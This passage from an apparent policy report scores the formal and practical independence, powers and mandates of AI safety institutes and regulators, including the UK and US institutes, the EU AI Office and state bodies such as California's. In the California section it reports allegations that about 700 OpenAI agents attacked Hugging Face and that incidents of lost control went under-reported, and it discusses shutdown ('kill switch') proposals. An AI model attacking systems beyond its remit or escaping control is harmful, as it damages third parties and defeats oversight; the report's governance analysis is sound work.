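The British institute is a unit inside a government department. Its founding document gives its head no fixed term, no bar on other government posts and no requirement of independence, each of which scores 0. The document doesn't mention dismissal, and this omission scores 0.33, so H is 0.33 divided by four, or 0.08. Ministers can overrule the institute on anything, so R is 0. They also control its budget, organisation and staffing, which each score 0. Outside donors pay for part of a research fund that the institute runs, and Gilardi gives 0.5 for a mixture of public and external money, so F is 0.5 divided by four, or 0.13. The total is 0.07.

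The same reasoning applies to the American centre, which is part of the Commerce Department and depends on government money, and to the EU AI Office, which depends on the Commission's money. The fourth case is the American centre as it would be under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the House bill that would write the centre's tasks into law. The last row is a hypothetical amendment to the bill, which would give the director a five-year term, renewable once, allow dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy, and declare the centre independent.

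| Body | H | R | F | Score | Score if competences counted | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 0.08 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 | November 2026 |
| US centre (CAISSI) | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.02 | November 2026 |
| European AI Office | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.27 | December 2026 |
| US centre under the House bill | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.02 | June 2026 |
| US centre with a protected director (hypothetical) | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.17 | – |

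The competences column shows the effect of the double counting. The AI Office gets 1 there because it alone supervises the developers of general-purpose models, and nearly all of its 0.27 score comes from that one answer. It would outrank an American centre even if nobody could fire that centre's director over a finding.

The real bodies all score close to 0, where Gilardi placed ministries that regulate directly. A strict coder would also remove the British institute's small lead, because the donors' money goes to outside researchers. Treating silence as missing information, as Hanretty and Koop advise, would slightly lower every real body's score without changing the order.

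The House bill would not change the centre's score on this scale, since its reported terms concern the centre's tasks, its funding and a study of its future. Transformer argues that a law would at least insulate the centre from political influence and keep a hostile administration from abolishing it. A law would protect the centre from abolition, which the index does not measure, but it would do less to prevent political influence, because a president could still replace the director every three months. Preventing that would require clauses on the director's term and dismissal, as it would for the arm's-length body that British ministers once promised.

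### What EU law asks of national authorities

EU law requires one group of AI overseers to be independent, the national authorities that enforce most of the AI Act. Article 70 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, makes every member state name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify high-risk systems. Both authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and governments must give them adequate money, staff and equipment.

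Article 70 does not specify how to protect the authorities' independence. It sets no term of office and no rule on dismissal, and it doesn't forbid ministers to give instructions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is much stricter about data protection authorities. Their members may not take instructions from anyone, they serve for at least four years, and a government can remove them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer qualify for the job. An agency could satisfy the wording of Article 70 and still score close to 0 on Gilardi's questions. But for high-risk AI in policing, border control, the courts and elections, Article 74 requires the supervisor to be either a data protection authority or a body that meets similar conditions.

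Member states have used this freedom differently. Spain set up a new agency, AESIA, before the Act was final. Its statute, Royal Decree 729 of 2023, makes the government's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI its president. Italy chose existing agencies in Law 132 of 2025 and gave market surveillance to the National Cybersecurity Agency. Under that agency's founding decree, the prime minister appoints and can dismiss its director, who serves a renewable term of up to four years. On Gilardi's scale, the term scores at most 0.4 and the dismissal rule scores 0.

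In a draft law of September 2025, Germany's digital ministry proposed that the Federal Network Agency supervise most systems and that a separate independent chamber inside it handle the sensitive uses covered by Article 74. This design comes closest to the Act's text because it adds protection where the Act requires more, but it leaves ordinary cases with an agency that answers to a ministry. Spain and Italy rely on officials to be impartial even though politicians can choose and supervise them.

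### From paper to practice

Formal scores predict practice badly even for established regulators. Gilardi and Maggetti compared the two for 16 European agencies. Their evidence on practice included how often people moved between the agency and politics or industry, whether appointments were partisan, and who influenced the budget. The line that fits the data best is:

de facto independence = 0.32 + 0.37 × formal independence

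The standard error of the slope is 0.43, larger than the slope, and the formula explains about 5 per cent of the variation. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, while the Dutch telecoms regulator was less independent than it looked on paper. Hanretty and Koop's revised index does slightly better on the same agencies, with a correlation of 0.34 instead of 0.23, but neither correlation is statistically significant with so few cases.

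A likely reason is that a statute helps only if people use it. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) argues that formal safeguards must inform the daily work of leaders and staff, and that an agency's ability to act independently depends heavily on how it attracts and keeps its people.

There is too little evidence on AI institutes to score their independence in practice numerically, so a rougher rating with three categories is used here. A body's independence from a given outsider is "low" if, within the past year, that outsider has overridden it or blocked its work on appointments, testing or publication. It is "proven" if the body has withstood a documented attempt to do so, and "untested" if nobody has reported an attempt.

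### The American centre in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove him four days into his tenure. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post wrote that Burns had to leave after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the administration. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) gives the department's version, quoting sources who said that Burns was still onboarding when the department picked someone else. Neither account includes any complaint about his work.

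The replacement was Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's science office in President Trump's first term. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, according to a senior department official whose account CNA relayed in October. They were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

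On 2 June the president signed the executive order on advanced AI. It told the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking skills. The NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, says some officials complained that this gave a new group work the centre was already doing. The Journal report also revealed the instruction to stop publishing and named Cairncross among the officials who gave it. Those officials worried that advanced models could help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons.

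That worry is reasonable, since a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help an attacker choose a tool. But it explains only part of what was left out, because results on propaganda and censorship would not help attackers. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained in August that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered those two topics, although the president's AI Action Plan had asked for such tests.

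The halt was also less complete than the first reports suggested. In July the centre published CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at its release. The same month, the centre and the British institute released a joint study, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Both concerned foreign competitors. An evaluator that may report on rivals' products but not on its own country's is less independent than one that publishes nothing, in the sense that readers can now infer something from its silence.

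Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June to ask that the centre's research be published "to the extent possible". He gave commercial as well as scientific reasons, noting that the centre's earlier findings of security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models had helped American businesses avoid them.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the administration gave no reason. Khanna's letter counts him among the directors the White House had ousted, but the other accounts describe a resignation. In *SCOOP*, Mitchell (2026) quotes a Commerce spokesperson saying that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would run the centre as acting director. Raman still held both jobs in November. Also in July, the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to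 coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. It named the Commerce Department as a participant but not the department's AI testers.

In October The Information, a technology news site, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that by 8 November staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

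The departures of the two directors and the acting arrangement are a matter of public record. The informal reporting rests on two unnamed sources, and the plan to move staff rests on one. Even without those reports, the removal of Burns and the order on publication are enough to code the centre's independence from its own government as "low" in November 2026.

The British institute has almost the same formal score, but its experience has been very different. In July 2026, while the American centre was publishing only on Chinese models, the AI Security Institute reported how well two open-weight models performed in simulated cyber-attacks. It had already disclosed misconduct by agents in its own tests. No minister is reported to have blocked its findings, but its independence from ministers is "untested", because no rule would stop a minister from giving the same order the White House gave.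 In 2025 the government rewrote the institute's mandate by press release.

### The case for being close to the president

ABC News reports that some people welcome the move towards the White House, arguing that working nearer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre's budget of $10 million a year is about one eighth of the British institute's. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown why the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions.

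The June decision on Anthropic's models supports this argument, because the centre's tests seem to have mattered much less than the views of people close to the president. An expert in the room can correct a mistaken claim before the decision, whereas a published report may arrive too late. Britain is a better example. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer considers the institute more influential in government than its American counterpart. Gilardi's index gives an agency a lower score if its head may hold another government post, so an arrangement that increases influence can reduce formal independence.

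But the American record so far does not support the argument. If the Commerce official's account is right, White House officials had been helping to run the centre since about April. In the following months, the centre had little say over Anthropic's models, lost most of its right to publish and was left out of Gold Eagle. Supporters can reply that the closer arrangement began only in the autumn and needs time.

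Influence of this kind also depends on particular people staying in favour, and a centre attached to one official is exposed to that official's disputes. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had moved to an advisory council, that his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave within weeks, and that Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had clashed.

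The centre's staff can advise the president and remain independent, provided the president's staff don't decide what the centre finds. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The British arrangement suggests that advice doesn't require such control, since Leung's second job has not stopped the institute from publishing. If the White House wanted only better coordination, it could move the officials and still leave the centre free to publish, subject to a security review that removed dangerous details and gave reasons for each cut.

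### The influence of developers

Developers have no authority over an institute, but they hold things it needs, including access. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that the companies largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns. Independent evaluation therefore relies on the "goodwill" of a few companies. Evaluators have complained of very short deadlines and missing information about models.

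The paper is mainly about private evaluators, and several of its authors work for organisations that do such evaluations, so they have an interest in firmer rules. But public institutes that test by consent face the same problem, because staff who expect to ask a developer for its next model have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one, even if nobody tells them to. The British government's refusal to criticise Anthropic over Mythos 5.1 in September may be an example, though ministers also had a diplomatic dispute to settle.

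However, the institute's dependence has not stopped it from finding faults or the companies from publishing them. Transformer counted multiple vulnerabilities credited to the British institute in OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and in Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, but none credited to the American centre. This evidence is inconclusive because the companies wrote those documents and chose what to include. A better sign of independence would be a serious finding that the institute published against a developer's wishes. Without such a case, the British institute's independence from developers is also "untested".

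Companies also employ most of the people who can do this work. Paul Christiano, the American centre's head of AI safety in July 2026, once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. Gilardi and Maggetti count frequent movement between a regulator and its industry as a sign of weak independence, but some movement is inevitable in a field this small. A ban on such moves would leave an institute without experts. Barring former employees from testing their old company's models for a year or two would do much less harm, as would requiring evaluators to wait before taking jobs in the industry.

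Hostility to Anthropic is a more likely explanation for Burns's removal than concern about conflicts of interest. He had worked for Anthropic, whose models he would have tested, but officials who feared divided loyalties should have worried just as much about his time at OpenAI, or about Christiano's. A general rule on conflicts of interest would have protected the centre. By objecting to one company, the White House showed staff that their careers depended on the administration's current disputes.

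In Britain, the most visible link between the institute and AI companies is money. The institute's Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems act as their makers intend. In February 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the fund had reached £27 million, of which £5.6 million, about a fifth, came from OpenAI. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also back it, as do charities, public research funders and the Australian and Canadian governments' research bodies. The first round of grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

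The institute tests the models of several of these donors. Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and a researcher from Google DeepMind both sit on the project's expert advisory board. The release does not explain whether board members step aside when a grant concerns their own employer.

The danger is easy to overstate. The money pays outside researchers, not the institute's testers, and is small compared with the institute's own budget. There is no evidence that a donation has changed a test result. Alignment research is also a public good that companies may underfund, so there is a case for making them pay for it.

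Companies give this money voluntarily and can stop. Outside income raises a body's score on Gilardi's index because many European regulators live on fees that the law obliges firms to pay. A firm that receives a bad report must still pay a compulsory fee, but it can decline to renew a gift. The same score of 0.5 can therefore mean that a body is protected from firms or exposed to them. The British government could remove most of the exposure by charging every large developer a fixed levy, or by having donors commit their money for several years and keeping the donors' staff out of grant decisions. Kalkar and colleagues also want to separate those who pay from those who evaluate.

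A small budget can make an institute more dependent on industry than a gift from a company does. Gilardi and Maggetti include an adequate budget among their signs of independence from industry. An institute that can't afford its own experts, computers and secure laboratories has to rely on the companies' tests and explanations. Judged by its budget, the American centre is more exposed to this dependence than the British one, although no company helps fund its research.

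### Foreign governments

Neither index covers independence from foreign governments, because the governments that set up electricity or telecoms regulators seldom had to worry about it. For AI testers, the most useful question is whether another government could stop a test without the consent of the tester's own government. The United States could do this to Britain in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to hold back new models, so Britain's institute is rated "low" on independence from foreign governments for that year. The same is probably true of every institute whose country hosts no frontier developer, since they all need models that Washington could withhold.

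The EU AI Office differs because it has a law to enforce. The hardest test of its independence will come with the first fine on an American developer, which the Commission will have to decide while also managing trade relations with the United States. Until then, its independence from the US government is untested in practice, regardless of what the treaties require.

Open-weight models are the exception because any institute with enough computing power can test them and publish the results. Once a developer has released the weights, neither the company nor its government can take them back. The British institute planned to run its full cyber tests on Kimi K3 as soon as Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer, released the weights at the end of July.

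## Where do state, provincial and city bodies fit?

The strictest AI-specific duties on American frontier developers come from the states. The federal testing centre works only by agreement, whereas a large developer that hides a critical safety incident from California can face a penalty of up to $1 million. A comparison limited to national bodies would make the United States appear to have no binding rules on frontier models apart from export controls.

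Researchers can code bodies below the national level for mandate, powers and independence in the same way as national ones. Subnational bodies also need a fourth entry for how a higher government could override them. This entry stays empty for most national bodies because they have no government above them.

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which train models above the 10²⁶ threshold and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and the state can penalise it for failing to follow that framework. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that this arrangement produces evidence for later laws while the technology is still changing too fast for detailed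 rules. One of them now works for the state office that receives companies' reports, and another now works for Anthropic.

That office is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with wildfires and earthquakes. The section of the law that Counsel Stack reproduces requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports.

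Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. This duty covers models that have not been released to customers. The EU AI Office may struggle to oversee such models if developers win their argument that the AI Act does not apply during testing.

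The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will learn about them only from an anonymised summary that the office must produce each year from 2027. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) explains that the law also protects employees who give the state attorney general evidence of serious danger. This gives the state a source of information that companies do not control.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The California Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, and the Government Operations Agency must set up a scheme by 2028 to designate private organisations that verify AI systems. The law behind that scheme, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire a verifier. None of the four public bodies tests models, so California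 has oversight bodies but no AI safety institute.

In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported in September that SB 53 did not apply to the first big incident, an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. The likely reason is that the law sets a high threshold, defining a catastrophic risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A 2026 comparison of the law with the EU AI Act by Gomez and others, cited by Schwab and colleagues, had already found that developers have no duty to report near misses and that the law does not add up related incidents that are each too small to count.

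California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older law instead. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has found.

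The suit seeks only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum. But it also asks for court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices. Those orders would put California on the top rung of the ladder of powers, even though they wouldn't rest on an AI law. A coder who recorded only SB 53 would miss the power the state has used. The allegations are unproven, and a court may take years to decide.

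The suit also bears on independence. Californians elect their attorney general, so the governor cannot dismiss Bonta as the White House dismissed Collin Burns. The director of the emergency office serves the governor and has no such protection. Both offices depend on a state budget that now relies on AI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that industry-related venture capital in the state reached $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn a deficit into a surplus. Suing OpenAI is better evidence of independence from developers than anything on record for the British institute. But an elected prosecutor may also benefit from suing an unpopular company.

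California may soon go further. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of stronger safeguards, two years after vetoing a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). The recommendations, published on 16 November, would let state officials halt a model at once if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The developer could then challenge the order in court. The recommendations are not binding (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

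The panel also wants the state to license auditors and to consider assigning them to companies. A staff member of the evaluator METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

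### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to the Californian law. Hochul had objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

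The main difference from California is that New York is creating a new office for frontier AI inside its Department of Financial Services. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that this regulator of banks and insurers will now oversee large AI developers in every industry. The office will receive developers' reports, a job that the original bill gave to the attorney general. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the office can also write rules, so New York will be able to tighten its requirements without returning to the legislature each time. California's emergency office has a much narrower rule-making power, to recognise federal reporting rules as equivalent to the state's.

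Sources differ on who will enforce the Act. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) assigns enforcement to the attorney general and oversight to the new office, while Davis Wright Tremaine says the department has broad enforcement authority. Davis Polk says the office will enforce certain provisions, which suggests that the office and the attorney general will share the work. AI Law Wiki lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts, and a fine of $1,000 a day for failing to file required disclosures. The office probably handles the daily fines and leaves the large cases to the attorney general.

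Strong rules can fail for lack of enforcement, as New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows. The law requires employers to have these tools audited for bias, and enforcement began in July 2023. According to Braidwood (2026), who runs a company that sells AI compliance services, a state audit in December 2025 called the city's enforcement ineffective and found that the city's helpline had misrouted 75 per cent of calls about the tools. The city's agency can fine employers, but this power has little effect if complaints do not reach it.

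### Utah and Texas

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has the unusual power to relax other agencies' rules for an individual company. The legislature created it in 2024 within the state's Commerce Department to learn about AI, protect the public and foster innovation. Under the coding rules for mandates, innovation counts as an aim of the office because its agreements directly promote that aim.

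According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the profession concerned must also sign each agreement. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice. The company reports every month, and the office must audit it while the agreement is in force. The office can end the agreement at any time for any reason. Agreements do not shield companies from lawsuits.

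Early agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers, help with dental diagnosis, and repeat prescriptions by Doctronic, whose AI can renew only what a doctor has already prescribed. In October 2026 the state went further with Nolla Health, whose AI can diagnose mild acne in adults and prescribe from a short list of creams and gels. At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. The company can apply for lighter supervision only after its AI has agreed with the doctors at least 95 per cent of the time over hundreds of cases, without breaking any rule that should have stopped it.

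The published terms show that the office uses its leverage. Doctronic originally moved to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, but the office now requires 250 in each group of medicines and has removed two drugs from the list. The state's medical board had also raised concerns about supervision of the prescribing trials.

Companies work with Utah's office voluntarily, as they do with the British institute. But Utah can let a company do something that would otherwise be illegal, and can withdraw that permission, whereas the British institute can withhold only its help and goodwill. Utah's office can demand information and audits, but only from companies that have applied. It has no influence over how anyone trains a frontier model.

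Texas has a body with a broad mandate and almost no powers. House Bill 149, in force since January 2026, created an Artificial Intelligence Council. The governor appoints three of its seven members, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House appoint two each. The council studies state law, advises the legislature and looks for undue influence by technology companies. The law forbids it to issue binding rules or override a state agency. The attorney general enforces the law's bans, such as those on AI designed to encourage self-harm. Because its members serve four-year terms, the council would score well above the federal centre on formal independence, although it has far less to decide.

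### Sydney, Dubai, Beijing and Shanghai

Australia's national safety institute has no enforcement powers, but New South Wales has required its own agencies to follow an AI assessment procedure since 2022. Under the procedure, called the AI Assessment Framework since 2024, agencies that want to use AI must assess the risks to fairness, privacy and safety, and refer the riskiest projects to a review committee. The framework is government policy, not a statute. It affects companies only when they sell to the state, so its power over them is comparable to that of Japan's purchasing rules.

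The Dubai International Financial Centre is a business zone with its own courts and commercial laws. Regulation 10 of its data protection rules, added in September 2023, covers systems that process personal data with some autonomy. A firm may use such a system for high-risk processing only if the system meets the data protection commissioner's audit and certification requirements and the firm has appointed an officer to oversee it. The commissioner can fine firms that break the rules. This is one of the few schemes that make certification a condition of using AI, although it applies to users in one business district and not to model developers. Two of the Emirates' federal AI bodies also have enforcement powers, so Dubai is not a clear case of a local body having stronger powers than its national counterparts.

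China has the clearest examples of city-backed AI safety bodies. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance opened in September 2024 with support from the city government, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its nearest equivalent in Shanghai is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the municipal government helped to set up in 2020 and which published a framework for managing frontier risks in 2025. Both do research and evaluate models, but neither can compel a company to do anything. Little is public about who approves their appointments and findings, so their independence is best left unrated.

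The national internet regulator holds power over Chinese developers. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to pass a security assessment and register their services. Provincial offices do much of the initial review, but they apply national rules and belong to a national system, so this comparison counts them as part of the national regulator.

### Who can overrule them

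How exposed a lower body is to override depends on what the higher government would have to do. Three grades cover the cases here:

- **By order.** The higher government can direct or close the body by an administrative decision. Beijing and Shanghai belong here, because China's constitution lets the State Council annul decisions of local governments.
- **By law.** The higher government needs legislation or a court ruling. American states belong here, as does the Dubai centre, which is exempt from most of the Emirates' civil and commercial law only because a federal law of 2004 says so.
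- **Protected.** The constitution limits even legislation. New South Wales comes closest, because federal law normally prevails over state law in Australia, but the courts restrict federal laws that would stop a state from functioning as a government.

Different powers of the same state can get different grades. The US Congress can override a state's rules for private companies, but it cannot order state agencies to carry out a federal programme. California's control over how its own departments use AI is therefore safer from Congress than SB 53, which regulates private AI developers.

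The federal government has tried several times to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them as part of a budget bill, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An attempt that autumn to attach a similar clause to the annual defence bill also failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with laws the administration considers too burdensome could also lose some broadband funding. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) counts three federal attempts that Bonta has opposed.

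An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one relied on lawsuits and money. The order does not seem to have deterred the two largest states with frontier AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act barely a week later, and by November 2026 California was accepting reports under SB 53 and suing OpenAI. Singer and colleagues add that Illinois has adopted a similar framework. Congress had not displaced these laws by early December, and the three leading federal bills on frontier AI would leave stronger state laws in place.

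The order may still have had some effect, since a state that depends heavily on federal broadband money might drop a bill before it becomes public. A future Congress could also decide differently, and developers would have good reason to support a single national rule weaker than California's.

Under SB 53, California's emergency office can already let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer that does so and then breaks the federal rule also violates state law, so California would help to enforce the federal rule. SB 53 cancels any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Texas law also overrides local AI rules.

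### A separate type or a recorded level?

The table codes the main bodies. "Strongest power" covers only what the body can do to companies.

| Body | Mandate | Strongest power | Independence | Override | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California emergency office and attorney general | Catastrophic risks of frontier models | Mandatory reports; penalties through the courts | Attorney general elected; office under the governor | By law; attempts have failed so far | December 2026 |
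| New York frontier AI office | Same | Mandatory reports, rules and fines from January 2027 | Inside a state department | By law; attempts have failed so far | April 2026 |
| Utah AI policy office | Trials of AI in regulated fields; innovation | Can end a company's exemption | Inside a state department | By law | October 2026 |
| Texas AI Council | Advice on AI in the state | None | Fixed terms; three appointing authorities | By law | January 2026 |
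| New South Wales framework | State agencies' use of AI | Pressure through purchasing | Run by the state government | Largely protected | 2024 |
| Dubai centre's data protection commissioner | AI that processes personal data | Compulsory certification and fines | Part of the business zone's administration | By law | September 2023 |
| Beijing institute and Shanghai laboratory | Research and evaluation | None | Unrated | By order | 2025 |

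One option is to treat subnational bodies as a separate type, mainly because they cannot do everything a national body can. They do not run intelligence agencies, they cannot join the International Network, and a state cannot settle a dispute over models with a foreign government as Britain did in October 2026. Separating them also keeps one country from dominating the sample, since the United States alone could supply fifty rows.

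But readers would learn very little about state, provincial and city bodies from grouping them as one type. They range from a council that can only advise to a commissioner who can forbid the use of uncertified systems. Their mandates run from frontier models to acne, and they don't all have the same grade of override. They also aren't the only bodies subject to a higher government, because EU law takes precedence over the national law of France and Germany.

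Making state, provincial and city bodies a separate type would also distort the results for national bodies. Of the eight in the earlier table of powers, only the EU AI Office can itself make a developer report or pay, so binding oversight of frontier developers would look unique to Europe. If level of government is just one column among several, California joins the EU now and New York will in January 2027, and the three can be compared directly. California's reports cover internal use of models, which the EU's rules may not, but only the EU AI Office can demand access to a model and test it.

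Recording each body's level of government also lets researchers compare bodies within a country. The American centre and California's attorney general deal with the same companies at the same time, so a difference in their results could not come from differences between national AI industries. One country could still supply too many cases, but researchers can solve this by giving each country equal weight in any average.

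It is therefore better to record a body's level of government as an attribute than to treat it as a type, and to list the grade of override and its date alongside. The date matters most for the American states, because an act of Congress could leave California's emergency office with no reports to receive, even if California had changed nothing.

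## What types appear when mandate, powers and independence are combined?

None of the published classifications sorts bodies by mandate, powers and independence together. The scheme below does. It is an original synthesis and needs the same testing as the older ones. Each body gets three codes:

- **Mandate:** frontier models, or AI broadly.
- **Powers:** none, borrowed from another authority, or the body's own.
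- **Independence:** inside a ministry, in an agency at arm's length, or independent by statute.

Multiplying two values by three and by three again gives 18 possible types.

### Rules and codes

A body has a frontier mandate if its official tasks cover only the most capable general-purpose models, and a broad mandate otherwise. Its powers are its own if a law gives it the job of using them, even if someone more senior signs the final decision. They are borrowed if companies must respond to the body because another authority can punish them for refusing. Having a powerful ministry in the same government is not enough, since nearly every institute's powers would then count as borrowed.

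The independence code records a body's formal position. A body is at arm's length if an organisation with its own head, such as an agency or a university, stands between it and the minister. It is independent by statute if a law removes its decisions from ministers' control. The AI Act's general requirement that national authorities act independently does not meet that test.

| Body | Mandate | Powers | Independence |
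|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Frontier: serious risks of advanced models (February 2025) | None: tests by agreement (October 2026) | Ministry: unit of the Cabinet Office (November 2026) |
| Canadian institute | Frontier: risks of advanced AI (November 2024) | None: tests by agreement (July 2026) | Ministry: part of the industry department (November 2024) |
| German AI Safety and Security Institute | Frontier: advanced models (August 2026) | None: expressly non-regulatory (August 2026) | Arm's length: core at two federal agencies (August 2026) |
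| US centre (CAISSI) | Broad: commercial AI in general (November 2026) | None: voluntary agreements (November 2026) | Arm's length: part of NIST (November 2026) |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Broad: AI safety methods and standards (June 2024) | None: publishes guidance (July 2026) | Arm's length: inside a technology agency (October 2024) |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Broad: trust and safety research (May 2024) | None: publishes methods (July 2026) | Arm's length: university centre (May 2024) |
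| South Korean institute | Broad: AI safety in general (January 2026) | None: a ministry enforces the law (July 2026) | Arm's length: inside a research institute (November 2024) |
| French institute (INESIA) | Broad: AI evaluation and security (January 2025) | None: coordinates public laboratories (July 2026) | Ministry: under the prime minister's secretariat (January 2025) |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Broad: AI safety in general (January 2025) | None: research body (July 2026) | Ministry: under the electronics ministry (January 2025) |
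| European AI Office | Broad: models and many systems built on them (July 2026) | Own: up to fines and withdrawal (August 2026) | Ministry: part of the Commission (December 2026) |
| German Federal Network Agency | Broad: most systems under the AI Act (July 2026) | Own: market surveillance (July 2026) | Arm's length: federal agency (July 2026) |
| German AI market surveillance chamber | Broad: sensitive high-risk uses (March 2026) | Own: market surveillance (March 2026) | Statute: independent chamber (March 2026) |
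| California emergency office | Frontier: catastrophic risks (January 2026) | Borrowed: attorney general sues for penalties (January 2026) | Ministry: under the governor (December 2026) |
| New York frontier AI office | Frontier: large developers (March 2026) | Own: rules and fines from January 2027 (March 2026) | Ministry: part of a state department (March 2026) |

Germany has three rows because its testers and regulators are separate bodies. The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026) announced on 29 July 2026 that it had become the country's market surveillance authority, contact point and complaints office for the AI Act, under a law that took effect that day. The law also creates the three-member independent chamber for sensitive uses that the digital ministry had proposed, according to a March description by Technology's Legal Edge (2026). The chamber has its own row because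 it has a legal independence that the rest of the agency lacks.

The mandate codes for Japan, Singapore, France and India are the least certain because they rest on short official descriptions that name no class of model. The Japanese institute's tasks, for example, are surveys on AI safety, evaluation methods and standards. But Araujo and colleagues describe all first-wave institutes as concerned with advanced systems, so another coder could reasonably choose "frontier". Germany's mandate could change. According to Tech Policy Press, the industry association Bitkom wants the institute to study only systemic threats from frontier models, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to also cover privacy, employment and healthcare.

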